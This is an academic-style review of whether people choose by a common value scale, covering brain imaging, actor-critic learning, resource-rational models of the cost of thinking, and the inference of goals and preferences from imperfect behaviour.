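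Other studies found a shared code across the senses. Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, used brain patterns recorded while people saw lotteries to predict the value of lotteries they heard, and vice versa. Dang, Antono and colleagues (2024), in *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex*, had people choose between sounds and coloured patterns that sometimes earned money. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked value for both, while parts of the nearby orbitofrontal cortex tracked it for only one sense. But the sounds and images all promised money, so these results are weaker evidence for a common currency than a shared code for different kinds of goods would be.

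Imaging also can't show that people use these signals to choose. Studying people with brain damage provides a better test. The patient EVR, who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, could spend hours deciding where to eat, studying menus and seating plans and driving to each restaurant to see how busy it was. Group studies have found milder effects. In their review *Economic and social values in the brain*, Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023) report that patients with damage to this area choose more variably, but that their preferences remain fundamentally transitive. Either other regions can take over valuing options, as the review suggests, or people can choose fairly consistently without such a signal.

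### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

A neural signal that tracks value might result from a comparison between options rather than contribute to it. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) describes neurons that responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse. Such neurons may encode which option the animal prefers, not what each is worth. A defender of value coding can reply that neurons have a limited range of firing rates and must adjust to the options on offer, and some experiments have found more stable responses.

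Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value on a true scale, two images that each promise 0.1 ml of juice should together produce the same response as a different image that promises 0.2 ml. They knew of no one who had run it. Cross and colleagues came close with pairs of goods, and found that the pattern of activity carried over from single items to pairs but the scale didn't.

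Hayden and Niv propose instead that people often learn directly what to do. In an actor–critic model, the critic learns how much reward to expect in a situation overall, and the actor stores a tendency to take each action. The tendency to repeat an action grows when the result is better than the critic predicted and shrinks when it is worse. If four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always takes one of the best actions, but its tendencies don't show that the fourth action is just as good, or that the second is better than the first.

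In one experiment, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought penalties less often. When they later chose between the less rewarding option and the less punishing one, they tended to pick the less punishing one, although it was clearly worth less. This makes sense if they had learned to pick one option in each pair and avoid the other. They could also have learned each option's value relative to the average of its pair, but then the values from the two pairs would not share a scale.

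Sripada replies that an actor–critic learner still uses a common currency, but only during learning, not when choosing. The learner needs a single measure of reward, covering food, safety and everything else, to register that an action turned out better than expected. This reply is correct about the model and answers the objection that such learners don't use value at all.

The reply also leaves unexplained much of what the common currency was supposed to explain. If the third action in the juice example becomes unavailable, the remaining tendencies are all 0, so they don't favor the fourth action, worth 3 drops, over the first, worth 1. In the "how else?" argument, the purpose of a common scale was to compare options in new combinations. Sripada's claim that all reinforcement learning algorithms use a common currency is also too strong, because an agent with the vector rewards that Vamplew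 and colleagues recommend has to combine them only when it chooses an action.

### Two job candidates

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that people use many scales, each tied to a particular standard, and have no overall scale for weighing one standard against another. They imagine a university committee choosing between two candidates, each with a teaching rating out of 10 and an h-index, a measure based on how often other researchers cite someone's work. One candidate has an h-index of 62 and a teaching rating of 4, and the other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. The committee can easily say who is the better researcher and who is the better teacher. But Walasek and Brown argue that it has no further scale on which a 22-point lead in h-index could outweigh a 3-point lead in teaching rating.

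Trade-offs are still possible within a standard. Suppose one extra unit of extraversion improves teaching by 0.7 units, and one of conscientiousness improves it by 0.4. Then a unit of extraversion makes up for 1.75 units of conscientiousness, but only for teaching. The weights would be different for research.

Without an overall scale, the committee can decide by one standard or count how many standards each candidate wins on. Both methods need only rankings, which is why Walasek and Brown expect people to rely on ranks. Counting wins can lead to a cycle, as in their example of three apartments:

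| | Rent | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment X | worst | middle | best |
| Apartment Y | best | worst | middle |
| Apartment Z | middle | best | worst |

Suppose home X beats home Y on location and size, Y beats home Z on location and rent, and Z beats X on rent and size. Someone who always prefers the home that wins on more attributes will prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings violates at least one of a few plausible conditions. Walasek and Brown infer that people without a common scale must be inconsistent. This is slightly too strong, because someone who always decides by rent is consistent, although they ignore everything else.

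In experiments that Walasek and Brown review, people compared apartments that differed in rent and distance from the city centre. Those who had the option to answer that they "cannot compare" two apartments did so almost 20% of the time. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment with money gambles, people said they didn't know in only about 3% of comparisons. The tasks differed in other ways too, but the contrast fits the idea that preferential gaps are more common between options that differ in kind.

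Walasek and Brown argue that brain activity can correlate with overall value even if people have no overall scale, because simple decision rules can produce the same correlations. Suppose the members of a committee choose between academic candidates by looking only at the h-index, and a researcher infers from their choices how much they value each candidate. Any brain region that tracks the h-index will then correlate with the inferred value, even though no member has weighed research against teaching.

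Sripada accepts that people who use such shortcuts don't calculate the overall value of each option, but argues that they use a common currency to choose among the shortcuts, weighing the accuracy of each against the time and effort it takes. Sripada also applies this idea to conflicts between mental systems. If a planning system values A at 12 and B at 4, while a habit system favors B without assigning values, the person can't compare the two outputs but can still judge which system is more worth following. Sripada cites experiments in which people planned more when the stakes were higher, but only where planning improved their results.

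This doesn't help the hiring committee. To learn which method is more accurate, people have to find out afterwards how well they chose. In a laboratory, the experimenter settles this by paying for good performance. A committee that hires by research one year and by teaching the next must compare a good researcher with a good teacher to know which method worked better, and it had no scale for that comparison to begin with. A common scale for choosing between methods therefore requires a common scale for outcomes, at least when the outcomes serve different values.

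### A third candidate

Adding an option can change how people choose between two others. In Sripada's example, candidate A has a strong personality and a weak work ethic, B is the reverse, and people choose each about half the time. Then S, who is very similar to A, joins the list. B's share stays at about half while A and S split the rest, so people now choose B about twice as often as A. Psychologists call this the similarity effect.

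This context effect contradicts Boltzmann's rule with fixed utilities, which predicts that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing A and B will stay the same whatever else is on offer. Walasek and Brown think such effects are also hard to reconcile with a common currency, because a common currency would fix the exchange rate between personality and work ethic. They suggest that context changes which standard people apply. They expect the effects to disappear if an experimenter tells people which attribute matters most. However, someone with a single scale could respond the same way by giving that attribute nearly all the weight.

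Sripada explains the effect with decision field theory, a model of multi-attribute choice in which a person's attention moves at random between the attributes. B gains on both A and S while attention is on work ethic, and falls behind both while it is on personality. These gains add up, with some noise, until one candidate's total reaches a threshold and the person chooses that candidate. A and S split the choices in which personality gets more attention.

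The similarity effect is also compatible with fixed rankings. If half the people care mainly about personality and half about work ethic, S attracts only people who would have chosen A, and nobody changes their mind about A and B. Decoys that raise the share of an option already on the list are harder to explain this way, because a new option can't make someone with a fixed ranking switch from one old option to another. Hayden and Niv think decoys work because people learn relative tendencies to choose, but they concede that a value scale that adjusts to the range of options would also explain their effect.

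Sripada responds to all such inconsistencies by distinguishing expected utility theory from the common currency view. Expected utility theory only represents preferences that a person already has. On the common currency view, values produce the choices, so they can vary with attention, memory and the other options on offer. This defends the common currency view against the objection, but it doesn't defend utility functions. A person could have a single internal scale on which values shift so much with context that no utility function fits their choices. Anyone who wanted to satisfy that person's preferences would still have to decide which of those values to use.

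Such an internal scale could produce the answers of Raz's would-be lawyer. The better-paid legal job is at least as good as the original on every attribute, so no shift of attention can favour the original. Between the better-paid legal job and music, the favoured option changes as attention shifts, and a small pay rise makes little difference. The Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce this pattern, but decision field theory can if most of the noise comes from attention. Hesitation that persists after a pay rise therefore doesn't prove that the brain lacks a single scale. But the totals in the model always reach the threshold eventually, so the only difference between a person who can't rank the two careers and one who can is that the first may take longer to choose and be less likely to make the same choice again.

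## Models of human decisions that add a cost of thinking

A higher threshold in decision field theory makes a choice more reliable but slower, and the theory doesn't specify how high the threshold should be. Resource-rational models address this by assuming that people think in whatever way gets the best results from limited time and effort. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) turned this assumption into a general method for explaining how people think.

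### From "good enough" to "worth the effort"

The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that a rational way of deciding must suit both the environment and the limits of the mind. He proposed that people often take the first option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. In an example from Lieder and Griffiths, someone who wants to win at least $5 is choosing among seven gambles. The second pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so they take it and ignore the remaining five.

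Later psychologists, especially Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, traced many systematic errors to mental shortcuts like this one. Lieder and Griffiths complain that researchers have proposed so many shortcuts that it is hard to predict which one a person will use in a new situation. They want a principle from which the shortcuts can be derived.

*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013), a computer science paper that dates from 1987, considers a program that helps physicians with diagnoses. A longer calculation gives a better diagnosis, but the patient has to wait. Horvitz therefore splits the net value of a calculation into the value of knowing more about the patient and the cost of the calculation, including the delay. When time is short, a rough approximation can have a higher net value than a complete analysis. To build the utility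 function, Horvitz asked the program's future users, specialists in intensive care and tissue pathology, how much speed, accuracy and clear explanations were worth to them.

In the early 1990s Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same reasoning to each step of a calculation. Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021) summarize Russell and Wefald's rule in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the final decision from doing it and then continuing in the best way, minus its cost. The decision-maker should stop thinking and act when no available computation has a positive value.

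Lieder and Griffiths apply this to people. Of all the ways of thinking $h$ that a person's brain can carry out, the resource-rational one is

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \Big( \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result}) \mid h] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost} \mid h] \Big).$$

The first term is the expected utility of the decision that this way of thinking leads to. The second is the expected cost of the time and attention it takes, which the person could have used for something else. Lieder and Griffiths think that people already have good solutions for most decisions through evolution, childhood development and learning. They don't suppose that anyone solves this equation before a small decision such as choosing lunch, because solving it would take more thought than the decision is worth.

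### How much thought is a choice worth?

Suppose one option is worth 5 for certain and another is worth either 0 or 10, with equal chances. Without further thought, both have an expected utility of 5. Someone who finds out what the second option is worth will take it if it is worth 10 and take the first option otherwise, so they can expect

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 5 = 7.5.$$

Finding out raises the expected result by 2.5, so the person should do it only if it costs less than that. The gain depends on how likely the answer is to change their choice and how much that change would improve the result. If the sure option were worth 8, finding out would add only 1, and if it were worth 12, finding out would add nothing.

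The best way of thinking can also be one that makes mistakes. Suppose that a full check costs 2, while a quick look costs 0.5 but is right only 80% of the time. After a favourable look, the second option has an expected utility of 8, so the person takes it. After an unfavourable one it has an expected utility of 2, so they take the sure 5. The quick look therefore gives

$$0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 5 - 0.5 = 6,$$

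compared with $7.5 - 2 = 5.5$ for the full check and 5 for no thought at all. It is the best method, even though it leads to the worse option one time in five.

The calculation takes the utilities 0, 5 and 10 as given. It determines how much thought they justify, but it cannot establish them or show that the person has them.

The method as a whole has five steps. A researcher describes the problem that some mental ability solves, then lists the available mental operations, the cost of each, and how much a more accurate answer is worth. The researcher derives the best way of thinking from these assumptions, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions where the two disagree. The revisions may change the utilities, but deriving the best way of thinking always requires some utility function to maximize.

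### Deciding what to think about next

After the quick look, the person should stop without doing the full check. If the look was favourable, they can expect 8 by stopping, and the check would raise this to $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 5 = 9$. If it was unfavourable, the check would raise their expected result from 5 to 6. In both cases the check adds 1, which is less than its cost of 2.

Researchers describe such sequences as a metalevel Markov decision process. It has the same form as the decision processes of reinforcement learning, but the steps take place in the person's head. As Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, define it, it has four parts:

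- The states are beliefs, such as "the second option has an 80% chance of being worth 10".
- The actions are computations, such as a quick look or a full check, along with the decision to stop.
- The transitions give the probability that a computation will change one belief into another.
- The rewards are the costs of the computations, which count as negative, and the value of stopping, which is the expected utility of the best option given what the person then believes.

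A strategy for thinking is a rule that selects a computation for each state of belief, and the best strategy is the one with the highest total reward.

Skirzyński and colleagues give the example of an investor comparing savings plans. Each computation looks up one fact about one plan, and the value of a plan is a weighted sum:

$$0.4 \times \text{returns} - 0.2 \times \text{charges} - 0.3 \times \text{lock-in period} + 0.05 \text{ if linked to the market}.$$

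An efficient investor looks up the returns first, because they matter most, and checks the charges only for plans with good returns. The weights represent the investor's preferences and are assumed to be known. Like the hiring committee that can't trade research against teaching, an investor with no fixed rate for trading returns against access to their money would have no weights to enter.

Finding the exact best strategy is usually too hard. A common shortcut is to value each computation as if it were the last, but this can be badly wrong. Suppose one option is worth 6 for sure, and another has two parts, each equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. Checking one part is useless by itself, because even finding a 4 only raises the second option's expected value to 6. But after finding a 4, checking the other part is worth 1, because the option might turn out to be worth 8. Starting to check is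 therefore worthwhile if each check subtracts less than a third of a point, but a person who looks only one step ahead will never start.

### Watching people plan

Testing these models requires knowing what people think about and in what order. Consul and colleagues describe a task called Mouselab-MDP that lets researchers observe this by using mouse clicks to stand in for thoughts. The participant sees a map of possible routes, and each location hides a gain or a loss. Clicking a location reveals its value but costs money or takes time. The participant can stop clicking at any point and choose a route.

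Psychologists used versions of this task in four experiments to compare people's planning with the best possible strategy. In the first, 95 people in the United States moved a cartoon spider three steps through a web. Every location held −10, −5, 5 or 10 points, all equally likely. Clicking on a location revealed its points but brought a three-second wait. Participants could click only on locations next to the start or next to one they had already revealed.

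The psychologists solved the metalevel decision process for this task and estimated the cost of a click from each participant's behaviour. They compared the resulting strategy with random clicking, with looking one step ahead, and with 48 rule-of-thumb models. Each rule-of-thumb model combined one of three search orders with up to four shortcuts, such as stopping at a route that is good enough. Breadth-first search checks all the nearest locations before going further, depth-first search follows one route to its end, and best-first search follows whichever route looks most promising so far.

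On average, participants earned 0.92 points per round less than was possible with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking would have. The optimal model predicted their clicks best overall, but among individual participants it was the best model for 45, while a version of best-first search was best for 41 and some other model for 9. Best-first search is nearly optimal in this task, so the result can't show whether people adapt their planning or always use best-first search.

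The second experiment distinguishes between these possibilities. Each of its 298 participants received one of three maps, with the largest gains and losses at the beginning of each route, at the end, or anywhere along it. The optimal strategy resembles breadth-first search on the first map, depth-first search on the second and best-first search on the third, and people's clicks changed in the same way. Across all four experiments, the optimal model beat every combination of rules of thumb in seven of eight environments.

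People also consistently departed from the optimal strategy. When they could click anywhere on the map, they tended to work forward from the start even where this had no advantage. On one such map, 92.4% of their clicks followed from a location they had already revealed, compared with 75.5% for the optimal model. The psychologists added a preference for working forward, which improved the predictions considerably. In the last experiment, where 93 people planned road trips by looking up hotel prices, the optimal model made the best predictions only with this addition.

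Imagining events in order may well be easier than working backwards. But a theory is hard to refute if it adds a new mental cost whenever people's behaviour doesn't match its predictions. Lieder and Griffiths recognise this danger and recommend measuring people's mental limits independently. Where that isn't possible, they suggest judging a model by how well it predicts findings it was not designed to explain.

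Training provides another test. Consul and colleagues found that teaching people strategies that a computer had discovered improved their performance on problems that required planning up to eight steps ahead. Skirzyński and colleagues had similar success with simple flowcharts. If a short lesson improves people's planning, the strategy they used before was not the best one they could carry out. Lieder and Griffiths allow for this with a looser standard, the best way of thinking given what a person has had the chance to learn.

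In all these experiments, participants see the utility function on the screen. Every location has a number of points, the points add up along the route, and in the spider task two points earned a cent. The results are good evidence about how people search for the best option when they are given a scale, but no evidence that they use such a scale when choices come without points.

### Biases as economical thinking

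Resource-rational models have been most influential as explanations of apparent irrationality. A well-known example is anchoring, people's tendency to keep numerical estimates too close to their first guess. Lieder and Griffiths model people as improving a first guess through small adjustments and stopping when another one isn't worth the effort, whereas the usual interpretation is that people think too little.

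A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this produces a bias. Suppose a first guess is off by 16 and each adjustment halves the error. The cost of thinking is 1.5 per adjustment, and the penalty for being wrong is 0.5 per unit of remaining error. The first adjustment reduces the penalty by 4 and the second by 2, but the third would reduce it by only 1. The person therefore stops after two adjustments, with an estimate still off by 4 in the direction of the first guess. If the penalty per unit were doubled, a third adjustment would be worthwhile and the remaining bias would fall to 2. This penalty is the utility function in the example, and the modeller has to choose it.

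Pierson and Goodman (2014), in *Uncertainty and Denial*, explain why people often want information that can't change what they do, and sometimes go out of their way to avoid it. In standard decision theory, such information has no value. They asked 300 people to imagine being locked in a room for an hour, with some chance of gaining or losing a sum of money on the way out. On average, people wanted to know the outcome at the start of the hour, even though they could do nothing about it until they left.

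Pierson and Goodman suggest that people want to know whether the event is worth planning for. A person in the room has three options: to find out, to make some plans without knowing, or to put the matter out of mind. To see how the options compare, suppose that planning for a certain event has a net benefit of 10, and that not thinking about it is worth 2 because it frees the mind for other things. Planning for an event that may never happen is worth less, because some of the effort may go to waste. With one simple formula for the benefits of planning, the values are:

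| Chance of the event | Find out for free | Find out at a cost of 1 | Plan without knowing | Put it out of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 50% | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 8 | 8.1 | 2 |

When information is free, the person should want it at both 50% and 90%. When it costs 1, they should want it only at 50%, because at 90% they may as well start planning.

The answers followed this pattern. Interest in free information rose steadily with the chance of the event. In a second experiment, participants considered paying up to $2,000 to learn whether they would gain or lose $1,000, and their interest peaked at an intermediate chance. The decline at high chances was statistically clear but small. A simple dislike of suspense explains these results less well, because suspense should be greatest near 50% whether or not the information is free. Still, participants only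 imagined these situations, and the standard theory is easy to improve on because it predicts no interest at all.

In the best-fitting version of the model, the importance of the event and the pain of paying both grow with the logarithm of the amount of money. Pierson and Goodman chose this function because it is standard for money, and did not derive it from their participants' answers.

### Inferring goals from mistakes

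So far, the models have predicted behaviour from known utilities. An observer who wants to help someone has the opposite problem, because they see the behaviour and have to work out the goal. They can do this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{goal}) \times P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}).$$

The second factor depends on how the observer thinks people plan. Suppose someone walks toward a red door and into a dead end. A perfect planner would do this 1% of the time if they wanted to go through the red door and 5% of the time if they wanted to go through a yellow one. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the person wants red is only 17%, so the observer should conclude that they probably want yellow. But suppose the observer knows that people plan only a few steps ahead, and would enter the dead end 30% of the time if they wanted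 red and still 5% of the time if they wanted yellow. The chance of red is then 86%.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents a model of this kind. Its agent searches for a plan until it uses up a limited budget, carries out the partial plan, and then plans again. The agent can also take a wrong step or briefly confuse its goal with a similar one.

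They tested the model with 16 animations of a character in a maze, looking for one of three gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. In one animation, the character uses a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem without collecting the keys it needs for the second, and gets stuck. The 18 participants included in the analysis recognised that the character wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door. The model's inference matched theirs. A model with Boltzmann noise and no limit on planning shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the character could reach without a key. Across all the animations, the full model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with people's average judgements. It did slightly worse than simpler models when the character had only taken a step in the wrong direction.

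In a second experiment, 27 people watched a character stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. They could tell that the character meant "pear" when it had spelled "paer".

These results show that the model judges goals much as people do, but not that it can discover what real people want, because the researchers designed the characters' movements. The preferences were also very simple. The observer knew the possible goals in advance (three gems or five words), and each was either the goal or not. The observer didn't have to work out how much more the character wanted the red gem than the yellow one, or whether the character could rank them at all.

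Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimate both how much an agent wants each goal and how far ahead it thinks. They describe an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to reach, but settles for blue when the path to orange is hard to find. If that path isn't any longer than before, Boltzmann's rule can't explain the change, because under the rule an action's probability depends only on its true value, not on how hard that value is to discover. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, derive Boltzmann's rule from a cost of processing information, but that cost depends on how far a person moves from their default behaviour, so it doesn't capture the difficulty of finding the path either.

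Jacob and colleagues replace the noise with an unknown budget of $k$ steps of thought. The probability of an action $a$ in state $s$ is an average over the possible budgets:

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_k p(k)\, \pi(a \mid s; R, k),$$

where $\pi$ is the choice of an agent that has rewards $R$ and stops thinking after $k$ steps. This would normally require a separate calculation for every budget. But many planning methods improve their answer step by step, so one long run also produces the answer for every shorter budget along the way. The method then looks for the rewards and the distribution of budgets that best explain the observed actions.

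Jacob and colleagues first tested this on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. The method predicted 44% of the agents' moves exactly, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model and 16% for a model in which every agent looked 20 steps ahead. It also recovered the budgets almost perfectly, so they infer that the remaining errors came from the estimated rewards, though some may have come from randomness in the agents' choices. If their interpretation is right, the agents' rewards were hard to estimate even though the researchers fitted the same planning method they had used to generate the data.

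They also applied the method to human data from chess and from a game in which people describe colours to a partner. It predicted people's behaviour at least as well as Boltzmann models, and the estimated budgets were related to the skill of players and their partners and to the difficulty of the task. In games like these, the researcher can assume that all players share a goal, such as winning, and differ only in how far they think ahead. This is usually safe in chess, but a parent who loses to a child on purpose would look like someone who doesn't think far ahead.

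The approach is appealing for AI systems that learn from people because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, it gives more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer. They also hope it will rule out far-fetched accounts, such as the hypothesis that people are trying to satisfy their preferences as little as possible. That hypothesis can fit every observed choice, and a general preference for simple explanations isn't enough to exclude it.

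*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) drops the usual assumption that an agent forms its beliefs rationally from everything it has observed. In this framework, memory is part of the model, so an agent can choose what to remember and at what cost. The paper presents the framework as a tool for simulating economies and computer systems, and does not fit it to data on human decisions. Each model is a diagram with variables for the state of the world, the agent's decisions and the agent's utility. Benthall and Lujan mention that people may not have rational preferences at all, but the modeler still has to supply a formula for each utility variable.

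## What adding a cost of thinking leaves unsettled

A model that subtracts the cost of thinking from the utility of the result has to measure both in the same units. In a laboratory task, the experimenter can charge a few cents per click. Outside the laboratory, people give up time and effort to choose a better career, flat or lunch, and the model needs a rate for converting that time and effort into utility.

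### What is an evening worth?

Suppose that finding out more about an option is worth 2.5, as in the earlier example, and takes an evening. The person can't settle what an evening is worth to them, and any figure from 1 to 4 seems reasonable. Finding out is worth 1.5 more than the evening if the evening is worth 1, but 1.5 less if the evening is worth 4, so the model can't determine whether this person should do the extra thinking.

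A modeller could treat every figure from 1 to 4 as equally likely, which gives an average cost of 2.5 and makes the person exactly indifferent. That is reasonable if the person only lacks information, such as how long the search will take. But if they can't say how much an evening matters to them, the average implies that raising the benefit to 2.6 would settle the question, when they may still be just as torn. This is the small-improvement argument applied to thinking instead of careers.

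Lieder and Griffiths have a good reply. They derive the exchange rate from what else the person could do. They start with a utility function over the person's whole life, so the cost of thinking is the utility the person gives up elsewhere, and cost and benefit share a unit.

This reply works if the person can rank whole lives. Suppose they could spend the evening thinking about which career to choose or visiting a sick friend. The cost of thinking then depends on how they rank the visit against a slightly better chance of choosing the right career, and they may have no such ranking.

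Researchers often estimate the rate from behaviour instead, as the psychologists in the spider experiment did with clicks. This method gives an estimate even for someone who stops at an arbitrary point. The estimate would be better evidence of a real exchange rate if it also predicted when the same person stops thinking in a different task.

Effort isn't always a cost, either. People buy books of crosswords and climb mountains that have cable cars. In a 2018 review, the psychologists Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola called it the effort paradox that people avoid effort but also value it, and sometimes value a result more because they worked for it. In an experiment by Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely, people who had assembled a storage box bid more for it than others bid for the same box ready-made. The builders may have been proud of the box without enjoying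 the work, so crosswords are a clearer example of people valuing the effort itself.

A resource-rational model can include the pleasure of effort as part of the utility, but choices reveal only the pleasure minus the cost of thinking. Someone who gains 1 unit of utility overall from a crossword may get 4 in pleasure at a cost of 3, or 1 in pleasure at no cost.

Another approach treats limits as constraints instead of assigning them a cost. In the earlier example, the expected result before costs was 6.5 after a quick look and 7.5 after a full check. Suppose the first takes one minute and the second takes four. Someone with three minutes before a deadline should take the quick look, and someone with five should do the full check. Neither needs to know what a minute is worth. Benthall and Lujan build such restrictions on decisions into their framework. Lieder and Griffiths' formula combines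 such limits with a cost.

Constraints suit deadlines and the limits of memory. They are less useful when people set their own limits, because someone deciding whether to spend ten minutes or an hour on a purchase is again weighing time against results. A fixed budget also gives each minute a value once it has to cover several decisions. The best split of an hour between two decisions is usually the one where an extra minute would improve either by the same amount, and that amount is the value of a minute. If one decision is about money and the other about a friendship, the person needs a common scale to tell when the improvements are equal.

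### Weak desire or costly thought

Even if a person has a definite exchange rate, their behaviour may not reveal it. Suppose someone looking for a flat with a garden gives up after two viewings, although each further viewing has a 20% chance of success. They may value a garden at 10 and a viewing at a cost of 3, so another viewing has an expected gain of 2. Or they may value a garden at only 2 and a viewing at a cost of 1, so the expected gain is 0.4. They should stop in both cases because the expected gain is less than the cost.

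The difference matters to anyone who wants to help. In the maze that Jacob and colleagues describe, a helper who understands that the agent can't find the path to the orange star can tell it to turn right, but one who infers that the agent prefers the blue star will lead it to the wrong place. A helper can often tell the two explanations apart by making the search easier, for instance by showing the flat hunter a flat with a garden and asking how much more rent they would pay for it.

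Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observation alone can't settle what a person wants, however much of it there is. They imagine an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation. The observer tries to explain this behaviour, $\pi$, by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner represents all the person's reasoning, including their biases, and turns rewards into behaviour. An explanation fits if

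$$p(R) = \pi.$$

For any reward function at all, some planner makes this equation true, because a planner can ignore the rewards and produce the observed behaviour regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann give several explanations that fit perfectly but are useless:

- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else. The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
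- The reward is always 0, and the planner ignores it.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The first is a degenerate utility function, which only restates the person's behaviour as numbers. Under this function, a smoker who has tried and failed to quit four times wanted to smoke, to try to quit and to fail, each at the moment he did it, so he has never made a mistake.

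When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the rewards reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The useless explanations are almost as simple as the behaviour, because a few extra lines of code turn it into any of them. A sensible explanation, by contrast, has to specify how strong each bias is and why, for example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

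We also can't use simplicity to tell a sensible explanation from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back before acting, the behaviour stays the same and the program is almost no longer.

These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are more complex than useless ones. They support this with the variety of human biases and the disagreements between people and cultures about what is rational.

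Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that assumptions about human limits can do better. They think deriving people's biases from limited resources would be extremely difficult in practice and would require assuming that people have roughly the same goals as evolution. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are more hopeful, and assumptions about human limits do rule out some explanations. A brain that works out the best option and then takes the worst does as much work as one that takes the best, so a shortage of time or memory couldn't explain it. A reward that is always 0 is also implausible, because people with nothing to gain would have no reason to think for an hour.

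But resource rationality doesn't rule out the degenerate utility. Under that utility, a person gets exactly what they want at every step without planning ahead, which is a perfect use of limited resources. If they also spend hours thinking, the modeller can count thinking as one more thing they want to do.

To exclude this utility function, the modeller has to restrict what people can want. For example, the modeller might assume that the value of a flat depends only on its rent, size and garden, and stays the same from week to week. This is sensible, but it comes from the modeller's prior judgement about people, not from their behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call such judgements normative assumptions. They argue that people must share many of them, because people often agree on who is acting irrationally.

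The same ambiguity affects simple comparisons. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of choosing one option over another as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,(R_1 - R_2),$$

where $\beta$ is the attention a person pays to the difference in value and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as a habit of picking the first option. If people choose the first option 73% of the time, $\ell$ is about 1. This fits a difference of 1 with an attention of 1, or a difference of 10 with an attention of 0.1. It even fits a first option that is worse by 2, if the default tendency is 3. Xing proves that collecting more choices of the same kind can't separate these explanations. A choice may be hard because the options are close in value, or because the difference between them is hard to see.

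Some researchers try to learn people's mistakes from data instead of assuming them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one attempt, which learned the mistakes and the rewards in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties. *More Than Irrational* (2025) adds to the list of possible mistakes with a general model of limited memory. Under this model, a person who keeps returning to the same shop may like it or may have forgotten that it doesn't sell what they want.

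### Choosing one thing at a time

The economist Modibo Camara studied what limited computation implies for people who have many decisions to make, such as an investor with hundreds of assets. Suppose two investments each offer a choice between a safe 4 and a gamble on the same coin flip. The first gamble pays 10 on heads and the second pays 10 on tails. If the investor's utility is the square root of total income, each gamble by itself has an expected utility of $0.5 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 1.58$, while a safe 4 has a utility of 2. An investor who judges the investments separately therefore takes both safe options and gets 8, even though the two gambles together pay 10 for certain.

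To find such combinations, the investor has to consider the investments together. Two investments with two options each have only four combinations, but thirty have more than a billion. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, shows when this search becomes too hard. His simplest theorem has four assumptions:

1. The person's choices always maximize the expected value of some continuous utility function. This has to hold for every choice between two lotteries, and for every set of decisions in which they can choose each part freely.
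2. An algorithm could make all these choices in a reasonable time, meaning that doubling the length of the description of the options multiplies the time by at most a fixed factor.
3. The person doesn't care which source pays which amount.
4. P ≠ NP, the widely believed but still unproved conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions have no efficient method of solution.

It follows that the utility function must be a sum with one term for each decision:

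$$u(x_1, \dots, x_n) = f(x_1) + \dots + f(x_n).$$

A person with this utility function can make each decision without considering the others, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. If they care only about total income, the theorem also implies that they are indifferent to risk, because a function of the total can be written as such a sum only if it is linear. The cautious investor with the square-root utility can't satisfy all four assumptions.

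Dropping the third assumption and replacing the fourth with a stronger conjecture allows some decisions to depend on each other, but not too many. In Camara's example, someone is choosing where to live and whether to buy sunscreen or a winter coat. They can plan their purchases separately for each location and then choose the location.

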